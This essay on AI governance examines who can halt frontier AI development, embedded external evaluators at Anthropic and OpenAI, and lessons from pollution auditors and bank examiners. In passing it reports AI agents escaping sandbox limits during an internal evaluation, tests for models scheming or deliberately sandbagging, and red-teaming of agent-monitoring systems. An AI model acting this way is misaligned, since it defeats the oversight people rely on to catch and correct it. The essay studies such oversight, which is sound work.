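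No one outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier sandbox failures before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee its investigation. Under the memorandum, the committee reviews practices in development and deployment, but the clause on halting refers only to releases. Whether the committee could have ordered engineers to stop an internal evaluation may depend on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

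The committee's capacity is another limit. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel whose concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm mental health. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. If each member gave ten hours a week, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. The board committees that developers promised in September under the voluntary White House Accord could have the same problem.

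### When stop authority is only a claim

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, offers a way to judge such arrangements. Its full definition of control requires that specific people or institutions be able to notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, and block or restrict what follows before it is too late. They must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should. An evaluator who can only publish a warning does not meet this definition, nor does a committee that learns about a training run after it ends.

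Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish institutional control from technical control, the ability to monitor and shut down the system. OpenAI's responders in June may have had the technical means to end the evaluation, but they did not understand what they were seeing well enough to use them.

The paper asks every developer to say publicly who can stop its systems, and sets four requirements for a credible answer:

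1. It identifies the person who owns the decision. A committee or a job title is not enough.
2. It gives the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. It includes a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
4. It points to a stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, or it admits that neither has happened.

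The paper calls a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". This is a good principle because the authority can fail in ways no document would reveal. The person in charge may be asleep or lack the right password. Engineers may not know they have to obey. An automated system may restart the job an hour later.

An unannounced one-hour pause can test for these faults. If 10,000 chips cost $3 an hour each to run, the pause wastes about $30,000, which is trivial for a large developer. But such a drill mostly tests whether a stop order can be carried out. OpenAI's directors would have passed one in 2023, since their dismissal of Sam Altman took effect immediately. It was reversed within five days, after employees and investors had time to respond. Only a real decision with a lot of money at stake can test whether an oversight body's authority withstands that kind of pressure.

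OpenAI's committee partly meets the standard. The dates of its powers and the name of its chair are public, and Kolter gave a number and two examples of the powers being used. But the public doesn't know who was responsible for the decision to release each model, and no independent observer has described how the two delays worked. The paper's rule that an answer lacking any of the four elements doesn't count seems too harsh here, because a sworn statement about two delays is much more informative than an untested power.

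The paper then proposes an outside supervisor who could halt training runs above a compute threshold, releases above a capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. This power would at first rest on a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. That would address the problem OpenAI's board faced, since staff have less reason to leave if no one will supply computing to an unsupervised project. But it would need extensive cooperation from companies that profit from fast development. The paper discloses that three of its authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

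A veto holder can also make bad decisions. Suppose delaying a model costs $50 million and releasing a dangerous one would cause $5 billion of harm. Stopping a model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1% (50 million ÷ 5 billion). Reviewers who expect blame for every disaster but hardly notice the cost of delay might treat that cost as only $5 million and stop any model with a risk above 0.1%. Captured reviewers, who have come to share the company's interests, might treat it as $500 million and allow any model with a risk below 10%.

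Holding individuals responsible can make overcaution worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A reviewer could similarly protect their reputation by rejecting every unfamiliar model. Users would lose whatever benefits those models offered, and these losses are much harder to see than an accident.

Adding more veto holders blocks more dangerous models but also more safe ones. The paper presents rocket launches as a good example of a system where one "no-go" from any station is enough to hold the countdown. Suppose each of ten reviewers catches half of all dangerous models and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently and any one of them can stop a release, together they catch 99.9% of the dangerous models but also block 40% of the safe ones. Real reviewers share information and blind spots, so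 both figures would be lower. False alarms are acceptable for a rocket that can launch the next day, but they are harder to accept if each one delays a company by several months.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest some rules to limit both errors. An emergency stop would be short unless an independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. Supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act, so that a captured supervisor could not stay silent. A mistaken stop would then delay a project by days instead of months. But a company could also wait for the stop to expire, and would have good reason to if it knew that the independent body rarely granted extensions.

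## What reviewers see, and when

A supervisor with the power to halt a release still has to learn of a problem while the developer can fix it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside reviewers work inside the company, on quite different terms.

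### Levels of access

A developer can give reviewers anything from the public product to a desk in the office. Each kind of access helps with a different question:

| What reviewers get | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What can ordinary users make the system do? | What the developer could have changed before launch |
| Early model | How capable will the released model probably be? | Whether the final version behaves the same way |
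| Model without safeguards | What could someone do after getting past the safeguards? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model cheat, or fail a test on purpose? | Any reasoning the model did not write down |
| Internal documents and data | Does the evidence support the company's safety claims? | What the company never measured |
| Staff and internal systems | Do the company's procedures work in practice? | What staff don't know or won't say |

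Testing a model only from the outside may not reveal the limits of its abilities, because only failures show where those limits are. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that conclusion relied partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

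Testing a model without its safeguards shows reviewers what it can do, including things it would normally refuse to do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers in cybersecurity and biosecurity tried models with and without safety measures. If a model gives dangerous help only without safeguards, the public's safety depends on how well the safeguards work. A flaw in them matters much less if the model can't give such help even without them.

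OpenAI also let several organisations read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The organisations were looking for signs of scheming or of sandbagging, which is when a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. A model can score low because it lacks a skill or because it is hiding one, and its answers alone may not show which.

Documents let reviewers examine a developer's argument as well as its model. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, flaws that months of testing the model could have failed to reveal.

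The outside review of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, is one of the few with a record of what the reviewers changed. OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It then changed the final procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers influenced the test, but a better test affects development only if the company would act differently depending on the results.

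Reviewers with access to internal systems have also found problems that the companies had missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Another did the same at OpenAI, working with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

### The test of GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined GPT-5.5 and its safeguards around the time of the model's release in April 2026. Transformer reported that the institute found a serious flaw in the safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity attacks. But the institute could not properly test that version, and OpenAI released it anyway.

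The institute probably influenced the product, since OpenAI reported fixing the flaw the institute had found. But nobody at the institute could say how much safer the product had become. A fix may stop the exact attack that testers used but not a slightly different one, and the people who found the original flaw are well placed to check for variants. Transformer's account doesn't explain what prevented the final test, so a shortage of time may not have been the only reason. The institute had no power to delay the release until it had finished testing.

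A review that leads to a repair needs time for a first test, the repair, and a second test. If these take 7, 10 and 7 days, the review takes 24 days. A developer that hands over its model three weeks before launch will have time to repair the flaw, but the testers won't have time to finish checking the repair. The voluntary 30-day window in the June executive order would be just long enough, provided the developer didn't change the model again in the last week.

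Access to the right version of a model is of limited use if testers get it a few days before launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. But METR, one of those assessors, said it had relatively little time, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

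For some risks, even a long test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the agents misbehaved much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot see. Apollo Research was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the attack happened during an internal evaluation, so readers don't need to trust Apollo's judgement to accept its point about the incident.

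### METR at Anthropic

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

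METR also had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the wider investigation behind the review. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had a team at the company working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

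METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The greater access may have helped METR reach this more critical view, although the two reviews covered different subjects and METR had already criticised the section on automated research in May, when it had less access.

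METR published the finding on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. Anthropic may have heard METR's concerns privately before then. But by the time the public learned that a warning threshold might have been crossed, the company had been able to use the models for almost four months.

On October 15, during this work, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to both EconoTimes and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

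A reviewer can have the right to publish a report without the right to publish all of its evidence. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's AI research. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But a second opinion would be most valuable where the evidence is ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

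*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this matters more for AI than for an ordinary audit. Accountants have an agreed method for checking a company's cash balance, but evaluators have none for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Even evaluators with excellent access must therefore use their own judgement, which other researchers cannot correct without seeing the evidence. Anthropic replies that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors. This reply is strongest for details of training methods and weakest for evidence about how the company responded to a warning.

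### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that analyses their internal workings) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the other terms.

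| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Six staff with internal tools, equipment and workspace | No company veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
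| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Editorial control, but redactions and no results about internal-only models |
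| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's assessors have more freedom than its outside testers had a year earlier. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo Research can now explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can ask for more access during its review. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would do at least some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

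But the terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has, and Transluce itself calls the two "not comparable". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to accept that condition, especially if the three dismissed researchers were right that their former colleagues are afraid to speak.

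OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Under OpenAI's process for confirming what assessors learn informally, Apollo Research may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the assessors can establish it independently. This check is reasonable because one engineer's remark could be wrong. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact, though Apollo Research can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

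The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to defend. OpenAI's worst known incident happened before a public release, and under a rule like this, the public might not learn of a similar warning until the company had launched the model. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This could be the most useful term in the agreement, because the committee's part-time members would otherwise depend largely on management for information.

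Narrow assignments have some advantages. METR can set its own priorities within a single training run, and a small team can examine one run much more thoroughly than it could examine a whole company. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but regards the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, which seems fair. The bigger risk of a narrow scope is that OpenAI chose the questions. Reviewers could give four excellent answers about alignment testing and still learn little about, for example, whether managers had overruled a safety team.

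### Reviewing companies instead of releases

METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess AI companies at regular intervals, rather than each model before its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

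A periodic review covers models that a company uses only internally. It also puts reviewers under less pressure, because no product launch depends on when they finish. But a company can change a great deal between reviews. METR's assessment period ended on March 16, and METR tentatively planned the next exercise for late 2026. A company that began using a model in April could have used it for more than half a year before the reviewers returned. A sensible schedule would combine periodic reviews with an extra one whenever a company starts using a much more capable model.

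METR wrote private reports for the companies, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication. Each company could redact information about itself, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

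The companies could also withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the disclosure of their information. This probably made it easier to recruit them for a first attempt, but it could have biased the results. If companies with worrying findings are the most likely to withdraw, the ones that stay will look safer than the industry as a whole. Readers of the report cannot tell whether any company withdrew besides the four that took part. Announcing the participants at the start would reveal any withdrawals, but fewer companies might agree to take part.

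### What close supervision did to banks

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The evidence on whether this kind of attention changes behaviour is better in banking. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied American banks that received more attention from Federal Reserve supervisors than similar banks did.

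Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause risk. To avoid this, the researchers used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. Data on supervisors' working time showed that the largest banks in each district received extra attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. A bank of a given size might be among the largest in one district but rank much lower in another, so the researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts and compared how they performed.

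The top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is fairly strong evidence that closer supervision reduces risk, and counts against the common objection that it must hold a business back to do so. The evidence isn't conclusive, because supervisors didn't choose the banks at random. The largest bank in a region may also be more cautious for other reasons, such as its prominence in local politics.

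The study compares banks that received more supervision with banks that received less, and all the supervisors had legal powers. A bank that ignores its examiner can face an enforcement order, while a developer that ignores METR faces at worst a critical report. The results therefore support giving more time and access to AI reviewers with legal powers, but are weaker evidence for doing the same for embedded evaluators who can only publish. The finding on profits may also apply less well to AI, because a developer that falls a month behind a rival could lose more than a bank that turns down some risky loans.

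### Review before the money

Reviewers can also start much earlier, when a funder decides whether to support a project. Stanford University tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) evaluated in *Ethics and society review*. Applicants to a large AI grant programme had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields read the statements and could ask for changes. The university released the money only after the applicants completed the process.

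The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. If each respondent represented one proposal and the review changed none of the others, it would have influenced 15 of 41 projects, or 37%, which would still be a considerable effect for a few pages of writing and some discussion.

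But the study had no control group. Some researchers might have made the same changes after talking to colleagues, and others may have exaggerated the panel's influence out of politeness. "Influenced the design" could also mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph about privacy. The university could run a better study fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some proposals to the review and having independent readers compare the final designs.

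Even so, a funding review has the clear advantage of coming early. Researchers can replace a questionable data source in a proposal by rewriting a page, while the same change at release might require a developer to retrain the model. The researchers also had to satisfy the panel before they could begin, so it didn't need to stop work already under way.

A proposal only describes what people intend to do, though. Reading OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 would not have uncovered the flaw in its safeguards, because the safeguards did not exist yet. A funding review is better suited to questions about purpose, data and who might be harmed, and a release review to questions about what the finished system does. For a large AI developer, the closest equivalent to a grant decision is probably approving a major training run. At that point, reviewers could ask which dangerous abilities the developer expects,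 what would make it stop the run, and how much time it has set aside for testing and repairs.

### Leaks, cost and delay

Developers have some reasonable objections to deeper and earlier access. An evaluator with unreleased models or details of training methods is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

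Anthropic and OpenAI have both arranged for evaluators to work on site with company equipment, which reduces this danger. But evaluators still remember what they learn. METR now has agreements with both companies, so its staff could accidentally help one by asking questions that draw on what they learned at the other. Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are part of OpenAI's protocols, can limit the problem. Separate METR teams for each company would also help, but evaluators would lose some of the benefit of comparing developers.

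Access also takes up staff time. Anthropic said an early collaboration with METR required significant scientific and engineering support. The interviews are a small part of this. If METR's 15 interviews each lasted an hour and involved one employee, they took about two working days in total. Finding the right data, removing personal information and setting up secure systems probably take far longer. Much of that work should take less time with repetition, at least for a large company. A developer with 50 employees would find it much harder to support a team like the one at Anthropic.

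Delay is the most serious objection, because developers compete to release models first and a review that begins when training ends delays release by its full length. Embedded evaluators can avoid most of this delay by working during training. Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's tests, for instance, doesn't have to hold up any release. If evaluators find a flaw, the developer still needs time to fix it and let them test the fix, and should plan for that time before announcing a launch date.

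## Who appoints and pays the reviewers

Evaluators who work inside a company for months learn a lot about it, but they also need its permission to stay. The company can influence them in four ways. If it chooses its reviewers, it can pick ones known to be lenient. If it pays them, they lose income by being difficult. If it can remove them, it can replace them after a critical report. And if it controls their future access, even reviewers who take no money have a reason to stay on good terms.

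An arrangement can create one kind of dependence without the others. Governments appoint and pay judges but usually can't dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. Reviewers can also depend on someone other than the company, such as a minister who wants a particular answer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a rare experiment in changing who appoints and pays reviewers, in this case pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The two-year experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit pollution audits in two industrial regions. The state's pollution regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

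Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will under the White House Accord. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants shopped around, and they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

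The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
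4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

These incentives were substantial. A team that audited the maximum of 15 plants would have earned 262,500 rupees less a year in the bottom group than in the top group. If the checkers picked plants independently, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have had an 89% chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

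Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The old system was even less informative for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%.

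About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the plants also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

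Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The researchers found that even the same firm reported more truthfully under the new system, where someone other than the client assigned, paid and checked it. This is unusually direct evidence that the structure of an audit system affects honesty separately from the auditors' character.

But nobody can say which change reduced false reports, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. The package also nearly doubled the auditors' average fee. The researchers have some evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors faced repeat visits but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. If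 a pool paid auditors well but nobody checked their work, plants could bribe them. If auditors were randomly assigned to plants at the old price, they would have too little money to take the measurements. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% drop in false reports.

The new system did not get more plants to submit audits, and about 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test how well a permanent pool would work once the industry had to fund it and had time to lobby whoever ran it.

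### Bank examiners who take turns

Reviewers can be lenient for reasons other than money. Under a 1994 law, American state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. After each inspection, the examiners rate the bank's health based on six components, including its capital, earnings and management.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare the examiners. A bank's condition doesn't determine whose turn it is, so neither side should systematically meet banks in worse shape. The sample covered state banks with assets under $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

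At the same banks, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, the component that probably depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks could tidy up their books when they knew federal examiners were coming, so the real difference in toughness may be larger.

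Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. The lower profits seem to conflict with Hirtle and colleagues' finding that closer supervision did not make banks less profitable. One possible explanation is that a bank's reported profit falls when an examiner makes it acknowledge bad loans, even if its business is no worse.

Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. But states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a bank with a larger gap between its state and federal ratings was more likely to fail later. This suggests that leniency delayed changes the banks needed to make. The evidence for this delay is weaker than the evidence that state and federal ratings differed, because a bad local economy could both make examiners more lenient and cause banks to fail.

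Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient partly because they cared about the local economy and partly because they lacked staff and money. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they tested. They found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there. That theory may still hold for AI, where developers can offer evaluators far more than a government salary. But rules against taking jobs with developers would not address other motives for leniency. A government tester might go easy on American developers because they are competing with China, and an evaluator might go easy on a careful developer because they think it must stay ahead of a careless one.

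### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets people outside the company choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management does not formally appoint them. The trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public offering.

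Anthropic's trustees influence development through the directors they choose, who oversee management. They do not review models or order anyone to stop training, but they can request outside reviews under the company's safety policy and approve the reviewers. The managers whose work is under review therefore do not control who reviews it.

A single vacancy removed the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes a seven-seat board in early October, with four seats for directors chosen by the trust. One of the four directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trustees could have filled his seat but had not yet done so. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive normally breaking ties. For more than four months, management could therefore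 have won any vote that divided the board along those lines.

The planned share sale also gives the founders a lot of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees will get another class of stock with votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes this stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help reverse a board decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten mass resignation to reverse their board's decision in 2023.

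Anthropic's founders have a financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, each holding would be worth roughly $20 billion. The pledge weakens but does not remove the founders' personal motive to put profit first.

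Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's outside lawyers explained that, as a failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. Anthropic has since changed its charter, and in early October the trust agreement was still not public, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trustees were.

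KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent, since both of its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, appear to owe their seats to the trust.

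### METR and its access

METR does not accept compensation for its model evaluations or risk assessments, but developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models. METR also relies on this access for its own research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew it would disrupt that work as well as any evaluation.

METR produced 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested after release without the developers' involvement. METR can keep testing released models this way whatever developers think of its work, but it needs a developer's invitation to examine unreleased models or internal monitoring.

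So far, there is little sign that METR has lost access because of its criticism. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and still had a team inside the company by August. This is encouraging, but occasional criticism also makes a reviewer more valuable to a company that wants public trust. METR's access would face a harder test if it said that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

METR has said that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. This is relevant when a developer cites METR's involvement as evidence that the developer is being supervised.

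### The American testing centre

A government testing centre does not need developers' money, but it can depend on politicians. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

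On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

The centre was already in a weak position to resist pressure. In April, the government hired and fired a director within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why.

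Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced an example. Publications stopped before the reported move, so the new reporting line can't be the original cause, but without them outsiders would struggle to notice if political pressure changed a result. The White House also negotiates with the same companies over voluntary safety commitments, so it could be tempted to hold back a bad finding until a more convenient time.

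One reasonable argument for moving the centre closer to the White House is that it might gain prominence and money. Staff who report to a senior White House official could also warn the president faster than they could through the Commerce Department. Even a fully independent centre would not change what developers build if nobody listened to it.

### Can reviewers be too distant?

Reviewers who are far removed from a company may not understand the work they review. Of Anthropic's four current trustees, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve and one is a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members can still judge whether a chief executive is honest, but they will need good advisers on technical questions, preferably ones management did not choose.

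Supporters of state banking supervision make a similar case for closeness, arguing that local examiners know their banks better. Agarwal and colleagues did not find that this knowledge made up for the leniency. Their results also suggest that tight budgets cause some of the expertise problem, because states with fewer resources had more lenient examiners. Paying for more and better staff would help without giving banks any influence over examiners.

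AI evaluators need a developer's staff to explain which logs matter and which results surprised them. That depends on trust, which is hard to secure with money. An engineer may tell a familiar evaluator about a worrying result but give a stranger only the documents that the rules require. Trust hardly mattered in Gujarat, because an auditor could measure a chimney's emissions without the manager's confidence.

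Reviewers can work closely with a company without depending on it for their jobs. An evaluator could work in a developer's office every day while someone else appointed, paid and replaced them. They might still come to share the views of the developer's staff over time, but they would not risk their income by disagreeing.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Evidence from auditors and banks |
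|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package |
| Assigned reviewers | Appointment | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package |
| Fixed terms | Removal | Neither study tested them |
| Rotation | Repeat business and familiarity | Discouraging in both studies |
| Random re-checks | Rewards for leniency from any source | Worked in Gujarat as part of the package |

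Pooled funding would cost very little compared with what AI developers spend on computing. If five developers each had six embedded evaluators, at $500,000 per evaluator a year, the pool would need $15 million a year, which is more than CAISSI's whole budget. The main difficulty is limiting the contributors' control. A developer that supplied half of a voluntary pool could threaten to leave, so legislators would need to make contributions compulsory and keep the contributors from running the pool.

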